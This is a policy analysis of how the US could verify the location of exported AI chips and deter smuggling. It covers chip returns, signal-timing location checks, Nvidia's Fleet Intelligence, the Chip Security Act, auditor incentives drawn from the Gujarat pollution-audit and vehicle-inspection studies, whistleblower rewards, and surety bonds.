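Under CNAS's 2023 programme, owners post chips drawn at random from a registry to an American office, so the inspector doesn't have to travel. In Avellar and Grunewald's more detailed version, an owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby embassy, consulate or commercial office. The owner would have to use an established courier, which makes it harder to send a chip from the wrong place unnoticed. BIS could lend a replacement while the chip was away.

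A chip that arrives on time was probably in the country when the request went out, but it may have been at another company's site. On-time arrival is therefore better evidence of which country the chip was in than of which building.

Avellar and Grunewald argue that owners would hardly notice the burden of returning chips, because they already replace about 4,500 of every million each year. Detecting the loss of 10,000 chips would take 460 returns a year, which would add about a tenth to that number. Detecting the loss of 100 chips would take 46,000 returns, ten times the ordinary number, so the burden would no longer be small.

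The inspection is most vulnerable when chips arrive at the embassy, because someone could send a replica or a different chip with the right serial number attached. Embassy staff would need training, secure storage and a bench for testing the chip's key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia. The registry would also miss chips that changed hands abroad unless re-exporters and foreign governments helped to keep it current.

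### Timing a signal

The last method uses the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends a chip a message, and the chip answers with its signature. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If the answer takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It is probably much nearer, because cables don't run straight and every device on the route adds delay.

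If the landmark is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, could not reply over fibre in less than about 25 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out mainland China, but the chip could still be in Singapore or southern Thailand, and the reply doesn't identify the data centre.

More precision requires nearer landmarks. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond, so the landmark would have to be in or near the same city. That would be precise enough to distinguish Hanoi from southern China, which the early systems could not do.

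A smuggler can easily delay a chip's answer, but the delay makes the chip look farther away, so it helps him only if BIS treats a late answer as harmless. The rule should require each chip to prove that it is close to an approved place, and count a late or missing answer as a failed check.

Making a chip look nearer is much harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that private fibre and fast connections could do it. An inspector who assumes that traffic takes the usual slow internet routes might conclude that a 10-millisecond answer comes from within 500 kilometres, but a smuggler with a direct private line could answer that quickly from farther away. The 1,000-kilometre limit holds for any fibre line. A radio link is about 50% faster than fibre, which would raise the limit to 1,500 kilometres, still well short of Shenzhen. A smuggler who controlled a landmark server could report any time he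 liked, so several landmarks should have to agree.

The cost estimates differ. Avellar and Grunewald put the software for the chips at under $1 million and the landmarks at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, for 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concluded that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The lower estimate seems to require using existing computers. Transformer notes that a demonstration on H100 chips ran its landmarks on Google's ordinary cloud service.

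Even if landmarks cost $12.5 million a year, that is only $12.50 a year per chip for a million chips. This is more than the $2.5 million IAPS estimated for random visits, but it doesn't rise with the number of sites, as the cost of visits does.

The method works only once someone has installed the chip and connected it to a network. A chip in a lorry, a crate or a warehouse cannot respond, and one that smugglers have moved to China presumably never will. A lack of response therefore wouldn't let inspectors distinguish an honest buyer whose building isn't finished from the Southeast Asian company in the Super Micro case.

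### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has moved towards this method. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate where they are. Nvidia also confirmed that it was building location checks based on how long chips take to communicate with its servers, reportedly starting with its Blackwell chips.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to install Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia will use the tool to confirm the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections, and will make its own physical checks after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The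 change matters most to Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Nvidia has not stated a start date or a penalty for customers that refuse. The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not cloud companies, including distributors that keep servers in warehouses. The requirement is still a large change for a company that had claimed there was no evidence of diversion. Nvidia can make the software a condition of future sales, while BIS would need a rule to do so.

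### Using the cheap check to direct the expensive one

Avellar and Grunewald propose sending inspectors when a signal looks wrong, with video checks as periodic confirmation. The savings are largest at small sites, where visits are most wasteful.

Suppose that, in the earlier case of a million chips spread over 10,000 sites, visits prompted by missing signals replace most of the random ones. Every chip has to answer a landmark each day, and an inspector visits every site where chips fail to answer without explanation, which is 2 per cent of sites in a given month. The auditor also visits 200 sites a month at random, whatever their signals show.

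| Scheme | Visits a year | Yearly cost, including up to $12.5 million for landmarks | Chance within six months of visiting a site that fools the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random visits only | 47,000 | $140 million | 95% |
| Signal, with alerts at 2% of sites a month | 4,800 | $27 million | 11% |
| Signal, with alerts at 20% of sites a month | 26,400 | $92 million | 11% |

A diverter who cannot fake the signal would expect a visit within weeks, sooner than under random visits alone. One who can fake it is much safer than before, so the saving depends on how hard the signal is to fake. The saving also shrinks quickly if power cuts, repairs and network faults set off many alerts, though a video call could settle some of these the same day without a trip.

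The random visits also test the signal. If 2,400 of them in a year found no diversion, the auditor could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 12 of the 10,000 sites were hiding one, provided that the visits reliably detected diversion. If they found several diversions at sites with clean signals, BIS would know that someone had learned to beat the system, which it could not find out without random visits.

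The inspection methods are also vulnerable to different tricks. Replicas can pass a count of boxes and a video tour, but they cannot sign a random number. A relay that answers from elsewhere might pass a crude signal check, but an inspector would expose it by unplugging the network cable.

Warehouse storage remains a gap, which BIS could narrow with a deadline. Every exported chip would have to respond to a landmark within, say, 60 days of delivery. If it didn't, an inspector would visit and switch on a few servers. In the Super Micro case, the buyer allegedly kept ordering for well over a year. Under a deadline, the first batch that failed to respond would have triggered an inspection within about two months, before most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers had shipped. Honest buyers with construction delays would also be inspected, but one power-up test would clear them.

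### What the Chip Security Act would accept

Congress is close to making checks like these mandatory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a version of the bill in March 2026.

That version of the Chip Security Act accepts software, firmware, hardware and physical mechanisms. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its definition, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Location signals and statements by the companies themselves are other options. Commerce would decide which to require, and one would be enough. The definition doesn't specify who carries out an audit, so BIS could presumably accept private firms.

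This could give the auditor scheme a stronger legal basis than a licence exception or a licence condition, because the duty would apply to every covered chip sent abroad, whether or not the sale needed a licence. But Commerce could also choose company statements, which would be the weakest proof because a smuggler would sign a false one.

Rehman, a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects to the word "periodic" because it would allow visits on a known schedule, whereas nuclear inspectors add random ones. She is right that the wording permits a weak programme, but Commerce could still require unannounced visits in the rule it writes after the act passes.

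Her other complaint is about the deadlines. The 2025 bill gave Commerce 180 days to require a mechanism, and the March version gives it a year. The deadline for a rule on reporting suspected diversion and tampering also moved from 180 days to a year. The study of stronger mechanisms is now due after two years, and Commerce would then have up to two more years to require them if it chose to, so they might not arrive for four years, though Commerce could act sooner.

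The reporting rule is one of the better parts of the text because a chip that stops responding would count as a problem to explain. Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a mechanism still could not confirm that a chip was outside a forbidden country. The March version also lets Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip, but does not require it to. Rehman's argument for making the record compulsory is persuasive, because without it random returns cannot work and signal checks are much weaker.

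### The argument over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill. In July 2025 it joined other industry bodies in a letter that called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of their feasibility first. In March 2026 it called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Companies also worry that foreign customers will distrust chips that report to American servers and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia has answered that they contain no "kill switches" or hidden access. Signal timing requires neither and doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, but wary customers may still distrust the chips.

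CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replied that Nvidia itself had called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes already ran on H100 chips. It called the demand for proof at global scale a catch-22, since nobody can prove that a system works worldwide before deploying it. That is a fair point, but a prototype running on a few machines whose owners cooperate is little evidence of how the system would hold up against a smuggler.

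Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips. He told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the tracking technology, and independent experts whom Reuters interviewed agreed. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

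Foster has an interest in the bill, and his account is one side of a private conversation. But Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks later, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to maintain. Feasibility also matters legally, because the March text limits Commerce to techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the act becomes law. Officials can cite Nvidia's requirement as a working example.

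### Where the bill stands

On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence authorization bill. House and Senate leaders had already approved, and he was the last lawmaker who had to agree. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites people familiar with the talks, who said that the act had changed little and that the full defence text could appear within days. They said the act would oblige the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so physical audits appear to remain an option.

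The act is not yet law. The White House can still press for changes, and both chambers have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century. If the president signs it this month with the March deadlines intact, Commerce will have until December 2027 to choose a mechanism. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced chip to have a verified licence before it could connect.

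## Will an auditor tell the truth about the company that pays it?

Good inspection methods only help if the inspector wants to find missing chips. Under Aarne and Grunewald's proposal, the importer chooses the auditor and pays it. An auditor that reports 70 missing servers will lose that client, and probably others who hear about it, while one that doesn't report them keeps its fees unless BIS finds out. A smuggler who can choose his auditor will look for a "friendly" one, as allegedly happened in the Super Micro case.

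### Two accredited firms and a hundred data centres

Suppose 100 data centres in Malaysia need an audit and BIS has accredited two firms to do them. A careful audit takes 4.7 visits a year at $3,000 each, so it costs about $14,000 per site. Each firm has 50 clients and charges each of them $16,000, so it makes a profit of about $100,000 a year.

One firm then cuts each audit to a single quick visit, which costs it $4,000, and lowers its price to $12,000. BIS accepts its certificate as readily as its rival's. Honest data centres switch to save $4,000, since they had no use for the extra visits. Smugglers switch because one quick visit is less likely to catch them. The firm now has all 100 clients and makes $800,000 a year. Its rival has to copy it or close. If it copies, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to $4,000. BIS will then have 100 clean certificates but know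 little about where the chips are.

In this example, even honest clients don't want a strict auditor. BIS can threaten to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, but the threat is weak because careful work earns so little. A careful auditor would make $1 million over ten years. A careless one makes an extra $700,000 in its first year alone, so an auditor that cares only about money will be careless unless its chance of losing accreditation is above 70 per cent.

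### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has had a system like this since 1996. Factories that could pollute heavily had to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state's Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the board had to recertify auditors every two years and could strike off any that filed inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

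Factories paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000 ($800). So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions, Ahmedabad and Surat, that had to have a private audit. They chose 233 plants at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one for two years, 2009 and 2010. They made four changes together:

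- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- They paid the auditor 45,000 rupees ($900) from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these second inspections backchecks.
- In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

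Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made backchecks at plants under the old system, where the auditors did not expect them. Those auditors had reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne dust, but the backchecks found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. They mostly chose figures just below the limit, perhaps because these were less likely to attract the board's attention. The table shows the share of dust readings that fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

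| Plants | Auditors' readings | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors. The auditors were still not perfectly honest, as the 39 per cent in the table shows.

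About six months after the last audit, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, mostly because water pollution fell. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits how the board punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity or water in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where it was slightly above. Truthful audits changed behaviour where a factory expected a penalty, so honest export auditors would deter few smugglers if BIS did not act on their findings.

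### Why nobody can say which change worked

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, so they could measure only the combined effect of all four. They also doubted that some would work alone. If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or share it with the client. If clients can still choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with backchecks. And if an assigned auditor's fee does not cover the cost of measuring pollution, the auditor will skip the measurements.

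The evidence on paying auditors for accuracy is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the new system fell through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. Reports at the other plants did not jump. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers did not randomize its timing, and something else could have changed that month.

Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors or countries, and that backcheckers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. The risk of collusion matters more for export auditing, which would have to work for decades.

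### What competition did to vehicle inspections

Many governments let private garages test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers choose the garage and want their cars to pass, while other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* by Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other test sites in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Since only 7 per cent of cars failed, that meant about one more pass for every hundred cars that should have failed. New garages were more lenient than established ones when they faced competition.

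That effect is small, but competition was much more important in Chile. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) covers more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles in over 50 local markets, about half of which had only one inspection firm. The government sets the number of firms in each market by public tender, so the researchers could compare the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived. On average, a new competitor raised the pass rate at existing firms by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for the pollution test alone rose by about 5 points from 90 per cent, so the firms rejected half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution measured nearby rose by about 20 per cent.

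Most of the damage came when a market went from one firm to two, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where nearly every garage already had rivals. The explanation is convincing, but it comes from a working paper, and other economists may still find problems with it.

The stations could not attract customers by cutting prices, since nearly all of them charged the maximum the government allowed. They competed through leniency instead. In the researchers' model, two stations charge the same price and drivers dislike queues. Suppose the price is $100 and a lenient station would attract 60 per cent of drivers if its rival stayed honest. Two honest stations each earn $50 for every driver in the market. If one of them cheats, and each car it passes costs it c dollars in expected penalties, it earns:

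0.6 × (100 − c)

This is more than $50 if c is below about $17. Once one station cheats, its honest rival earns $40, and would earn more by cheating too if c is below $20. If c is between $17 and $20, neither station gains by switching alone, whether both are honest or both are cheating. Both would earn more if they agreed to be honest, but the Chilean stations evidently didn't manage this.

Inspectors in Chile visit each vehicle emissions test station about once a week and still struggle to detect cheating. In New York, the state made nearly 7,000 audits of test sites in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. BIS is unlikely to come close to these numbers with auditors abroad. Some garages cheat by connecting the test equipment to a clean car instead of the dirty one, much as a smuggler would show an inspector a replica server. Bennett and colleagues report that a covert check in Salt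 Lake City in 2001 found nearly 10 per cent of garages openly doing this.

Tightening the standard doesn't necessarily help. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when one state lowered its pollution limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Similarly, if BIS required auditors to test 59 servers instead of 20, a lenient auditor would report 59 good results.

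### Two and a half centuries of ship inspection

The oldest ship classification society, now called Lloyd's Register, began in London in 1760, when insurers and merchants wanted to know which ships were sound. The insurers paid for the register, and shipowners disliked some of its ratings so much that they started their own in 1799. The two merged in 1834 after both ran into financial trouble. Today the shipowner usually chooses and pays the society that inspects the ship, and many governments rely on these societies to check that ships meet safety rules.

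This system has had serious failures. The tanker Erika broke up off Brittany in 1999 and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil, and the Prestige spilled more than 60,000 tonnes off Spain in 2002. Both had valid certificates from leading societies. But the industry has survived with owners paying, and the societies have tried to stop them from shopping for lenient inspectors. When an owner changes society, the leading societies pass on the ship's record so that the new one knows about overdue repairs.

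Government officials in ports also board ships and can detain unsafe ones regardless of their certificates. European port authorities publish how often they detain each society's ships for faults the society should have found. These inspections work like backchecks, and they are cheap because the ships come to the officials. Checking a server in Malaysia would cost more because an official would have to travel to it.

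### Assigning auditors when there are few of them

The vehicle tests suggest that auditors competing for customers would offer leniency as well as low prices. If BIS assigned the auditor instead, an importer could not replace a strict firm with a more lenient one.

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but only two or three firms might be able to inspect AI servers in Southeast Asia. Random assignment offers less protection when there are only two firms, because a smuggler could cultivate both. But having few firms does not itself encourage leniency. Barahona and colleagues recommend a single inspection firm for each market, because customers then can't switch to a more lenient one. Firms would compete for each market in a public tender, as Chilean stations already do for their concessions.

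BIS could do the same by offering a three-year contract to audit every site in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Bidders would still have a reason to find cheaper methods, because the winner would keep the savings. But a smuggler would need to corrupt only one company. A single auditor would also be hard to dismiss mid-contract, and BIS could not compare its results with a rival's. BIS could keep a second firm, working in a neighbouring region, ready to take over.

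An auditor also shouldn't sell other services to the sites it inspects. A big accounting firm might earn millions from a cloud company's tax work but only $14,000 from its chip audit. Assigning the chip audit would do little good if the client could punish the firm by moving its tax work elsewhere.

### Paying from a central pool

Audit fees for chips are easy to pool because nearly all chips come from a few large exporters. Nvidia or the server builder could add the fee to the price and pay it into a fund, which would pay the auditor. A federal agency generally needs permission from Congress to collect and spend fees, so a private trust might be quicker to set up. The money would be in the fund before the chips left the United States, so a front company could not threaten to withhold it.

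The fee should be generous. Suppose BIS assigns 50 sites to each of the two firms in the earlier example and sets the fee at $24,000. A careful firm would then make $500,000 a year, or $5 million over ten years. A firm that skimped would make another $500,000 a year but could not win more clients. A chance of about 10 per cent of losing accreditation would be enough to keep a purely selfish firm honest, compared with 70 per cent under price competition. For the company with 4,000 chips, $24,000 is about 0.02 per cent of what it paid for them.

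The pool does not prevent bribes. A smuggler who stands to gain $8.75 million from 70 servers can offer an inspector more than he earns in a decade. BIS can make bribery harder by choosing which servers the inspector tests and sending the random numbers itself during the visit. The chips' signed answers would go straight back to BIS, so a dishonest inspector could not invent them. He would have to help the smuggler fake the test on site, for example by leaving the network cable plugged in. This safeguard works equally well in Malaysia and Texas, no matter who pays the auditor.

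### Backchecks abroad

A million chips would need 840 visits a year. If a second inspector repeated 20 per cent of them, the 168 backchecks would take slightly more than one officer's work for a year, at the pace of BIS's overseas officers in 2022 and 2023. That would cost about $600,000, though large data centres might take two or three officers.

Backchecks are much better at catching auditors who lie repeatedly than those who lie once. An auditor that files one false report has an 80 per cent chance of escaping a backcheck. If it files ten, the chance of escaping is only 11 per cent. But the backcheck also has to prove the report false. If an auditor counts 500 servers on Monday and a backchecker counts 430 three weeks later, the auditor can say that the other 70 were moved in between. The second visit should therefore come within a few days, and the backchecker should look for the servers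 that the auditor claimed to have tested.

BIS must also decide who makes the backchecks. If two firms in the region check each other's work, each has a reason to go easy on the other. Gujarat avoided this by using engineering colleges that could not audit the plants in the study. BIS's own officers would also be independent. In California, state officials rejected more than twice as many cars as private garages did, according to research that Barahona and colleagues cite. Where a host government makes visits by American officials difficult, BIS could send a firm from another region, and the importer's contract would have to let that firm in.

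### Why pay for accuracy would need changing

The bonus worked in Gujarat, where more than 40 per cent of the true readings were above the limit, so an auditor that always reported compliance was often wrong. Diversion of chips is probably much rarer. If 2 per cent of sites had missing servers, an auditor that inspected nothing and always reported no problems would agree with the backcheck 98 per cent of the time, and BIS would be paying it a bonus for no work.

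BIS could plant errors instead. It could work with an honest data centre to put a few dummy servers in a rack, or change some serial numbers on the list, and see whether the auditor noticed. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal for such tests, in which the employer secretly changes something and sees whether the employee reports it. They thought backchecks were a good substitute in their case because pollution varies on its own. The number of servers in a rack usually doesn't, so planted errors are the better test for chips. Each test would cost about as much as a visit and take some of the data centre's time. The main difficulty is keeping the tests secret, since a data centre's staff may know the auditor's inspectors well by the third year.

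Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest of the four Gujarat changes to use for exported chips. Auditors would still be assigned, but through a regional contract, and backchecks would work wherever that contract let a second inspector in. Paying for accuracy would be worth adding only if errors were planted for auditors to find. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, so BIS should be wary of adopting the two easiest and expecting the same result.

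### Should the auditor pay for what it misses?

An auditor that knowingly filed a false report could face criminal charges, on top of any penalty for skipping visits. It is harder to decide whether an honest auditor should be held liable when it misses a diversion.

If the auditor had to cover the full cost of 70 stolen servers, a single miss would cost it $17.5 million. Suppose 1 per cent of sites divert that many in a year and a careful auditor misses 5 per cent of these cases. Its expected liability would be:

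0.01 × 0.05 × $17.5 million = $8,750 per site a year

That would add more than half to a $14,000 audit. Importers could afford it, but a small audit firm would go bankrupt after one miss and pay only a fraction of the bill. Large firms might decline the work rather than risk their other businesses for a small fee.

Courts have disagreed about how liable ship inspectors should be. In 2012, France's highest court upheld the conviction of RINA, the Italian society that had certified the Erika. The same year, a federal appeals court in New York rejected Spain's claim against the American Bureau of Shipping over the Prestige because Spain had not shown that the society was reckless.

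For chips, making the auditor liable for negligence seems the best compromise. It would pay if it departed from its approved plan or ignored an obvious problem, but not if a skilled smuggler fooled it. Backchecks and planted errors would provide much of the evidence of negligence.

Withdrawing accreditation is a blunt penalty when few firms can do the work. If BIS withdrew accreditation from the only auditor in Southeast Asia, hundreds of honest data centres would have no way to comply. The auditor would know this and might not take the threat seriously. BIS needs smaller penalties that it would actually use, such as withholding part of the fee, barring individual inspectors, or refusing to assign the firm new sites for a year. Publishing the results of backchecks could hurt large inspection companies more than a fine, because they have a reputation to protect in their other work. It would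 do less to a new specialized firm with no other business.

### Paying insiders to report

Auditors and importers can hide a diversion from BIS, but they can't easily hide it from the workers who handle the goods. The alleged Super Micro scheme involved thousands of replica servers, which people had to buy, unpack and label. A reward could persuade one of these people to report the scheme, whether or not the auditor is honest.

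The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would let BIS pay a whistleblower between 10 and 30 per cent of the fine it collected in a case that depended on their information. The whistleblower would not have to be an American citizen and could report anonymously, although BIS could require a name before paying. To receive an award, they would have to give BIS information it did not already have, under penalty of perjury. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. An employee whose company retaliated could sue in an American court for reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs.

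Lawfare compares this with the reward program at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, where informants report to the agency, which then investigates. Lawfare also describes a case in which the chip manufacturer TSMC reported a violation after outside analysts had alerted it, by which time millions of chips had gone to China. An employee with a financial reason to speak might have come forward sooner.

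The maximum civil penalty for diverting 70 servers is $35 million, so an informant could receive between $3.5 million and $10.5 million. If each person who knows about the scheme thinks there is a 25 per cent chance of receiving the minimum, reporting would be worth $875,000 to each of them. A smuggler who wanted to match that for ten people would have to pay $8.75 million, which is his whole gain if he resells the servers at 1.5 times their cost. People also keep quiet out of loyalty or fear, so he might be able to pay less.

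But BIS would pay a share only of what it collected. If the violator were a shell company with $100,000 in the bank, the informant would get at most $30,000. The protection against retaliation would also do little for a warehouse worker in Malaysia whose employer has no American business. Rewards should therefore work best against established sellers and server builders, where staff may know about a scheme and the company can pay a large fine.

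The Senate's text also creates a problem for the auditor scheme, because it generally bars awards to employees of a firm that conducts compliance or internal audits for the violator, if they learned of the violation through that work. A junior inspector who saw her boss approve a room of replicas might get nothing. The exceptions include someone who reasonably believes that the violator is obstructing an investigation, or who reported the problem internally at least 120 days earlier. A room of replicas might count as obstruction, but if the inspector had to wait 120 days, a smuggler shipping servers every month could send about four more shipments. If BIS assigned the auditor and a central pool paid it, the inspector could argue that her firm was not working "for" the importer. Congress could remove the doubt by exempting staff of accredited export auditors from the bar.

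The bar exists because auditors who could earn millions from a fine might leave a finding out of their official report and take it to BIS later for a whistleblower award. Paying auditors' employees only for exposing misconduct by their own firm would avoid this.

Representatives Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced a House version in December 2025 (Edwards, 2025, *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Strengthen AI Chip Export Control Enforcement*). The Senate passed its bill on 20 May 2026, unanimously according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (*Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). The bill was pending in the House in June, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), a whistleblower.law article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers and would benefit from the bill.

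This bill does not appear to be part of the defence bill that may carry the Chip Security Act. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) named three chip bills in the Senate's version, and this was not among them. Unless the House passes this bill before a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

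## What would insurers and guarantors add?

If 70 servers disappear from the Malaysian data centre, the auditor that failed to notice loses little money unless BIS finds out. A guarantor would lose a great deal, because it would have promised to pay a set sum for every diverted server. The guarantor could be an insurer, an association of traders or a surety, which is a company that agrees to pay if someone else defaults on an obligation. It would therefore have reason to charge risky buyers more, turn the worst ones away and pay for audits.

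Nobody appears to have published a scheme that uses insurers or guarantors to enforce export controls on AI chips. Aarne and Grunewald's proposal involves no guarantor, and Avellar and Grunewald leave the checking to BIS, exporters and accredited auditors. The nearest proposal, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, concerns a different risk. It suggests that AI developers should have to insure against the harm they cause, instead of hiring private verifiers. Insurers would have to judge that risk accurately, because they would lose money on claims if they charged too little and lose clients if they charged too much. Any version for chips is an inference from this kind of theory and from guarantees in other trades.

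### A bond on 500 servers

The Malaysian company orders its 500 servers for $125 million. BIS could require the company to post a bond of $200,000 a server, or $100 million in total, before granting the licence. The company would apply to a surety, which would examine its accounts, its owners, its customers and the building where the servers are going. If satisfied, the surety would charge a yearly fee and make the company sign an indemnity, a promise to repay whatever the surety pays out. The surety would also demand collateral, such as cash, from a company it did not trust. If inspectors later found 70 servers missing without explanation, the surety would pay BIS $14 million and then try to recover the money from the company.

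US customs already works in a similar way. Importers post bonds, usually through a surety, and if they break the conditions they owe a sum fixed in advance. For many breaches that sum is the value of the goods, or three times that value for restricted goods.

The bond would help most with shell companies, which large fines hardly deter. No sensible surety would guarantee $100 million for a shell company with $100,000 in the bank without holding collateral, so the company would have to provide that collateral before it received any servers.

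The size of the bond depends on how likely BIS is to discover a diversion. A smuggler gains $125,000 by reselling a server at 1.5 times its price, or $250,000 at twice its price. If he must put up the whole bond himself, and leaving aside fines and prison, these are the smallest bonds that would make diversion a losing bet:

| Chance of discovery | Resale at 1.5 times the price | Resale at twice the price |
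|---|---|---|
| 95% | $132,000 a server | $263,000 a server |
| 30% | $417,000 a server | $833,000 a server |

If the chance of discovery were 95 per cent, a bond of $200,000 per server would deter illegal resale at the lower resale price but not at the higher one. If the chance were 30 per cent, even a customs-style bond of three times the server's value, or $750,000, would not deter it at the higher price.

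Honest newcomers would bear much of the cost. A large, well-known cloud company could probably get a bond with no collateral for a modest fee. A start-up with no record might have to post the full $100 million as collateral, which at 8 per cent interest would cost it $8 million a year, compared with about $14,000 for the audits.

Full collateral also undermines the reason for having a guarantor, because a guarantor will pay for checks only if some of its own money is at risk. A surety that holds $100 million of the buyer's cash against a $100 million bond can't lose anything, so it has no reason to send inspectors. The arrangement still makes a penalty collectable, but a simple deposit would do the same.

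The US Treasury lists the sureties that may write federal bonds, and generally caps each bond at a tenth of the surety's capital and surplus unless other firms share the risk. A surety would therefore need $1 billion of capital and surplus to write the Malaysian company's bond on its own. Bonds for a million chips would total $25 billion at the same rate.

### What an audit is worth to an insurer

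Suppose an insurer guarantees the full $100 million with no collateral, and there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the company diverts all the servers. The insurer expects to pay:

$100 million × 0.02 = $2 million a year

An audit that halves the risk saves the insurer $1 million a year, so the insurer should be willing to pay up to that much for it. An auditor whose visits cost about $14,000 a year would be far below that limit.

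That calculation assumes that every diversion is detected. If only 30 per cent are, which is close to Epoch AI's median guess for chip smuggling, the insurer expects to pay $0.6 million, and an audit that halves the risk is worth $0.3 million. When a diversion goes undetected, the insurer keeps the premium, pays nothing and has no reason to want it discovered.

$0.3 million is still far more than the audit costs, so the insurer might seem willing to pay for it anyway. But a good audit also reveals diversions that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and the insurer has to pay for those. The value of an audit to the insurer is:

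guarantee × (risk before × share discovered before − risk after × share discovered after)

| Situation | Expected payout without the audit | Expected payout with the audit | Value of the audit to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every diversion comes to light anyway | $2.0 million | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 30% come to light, and the audit reveals no more | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
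| 30% come to light without the audit, 95% with it | $0.6 million | $0.95 million | −$0.35 million |
| BIS's own checks find 95% either way | $1.9 million | $0.95 million | $0.95 million |

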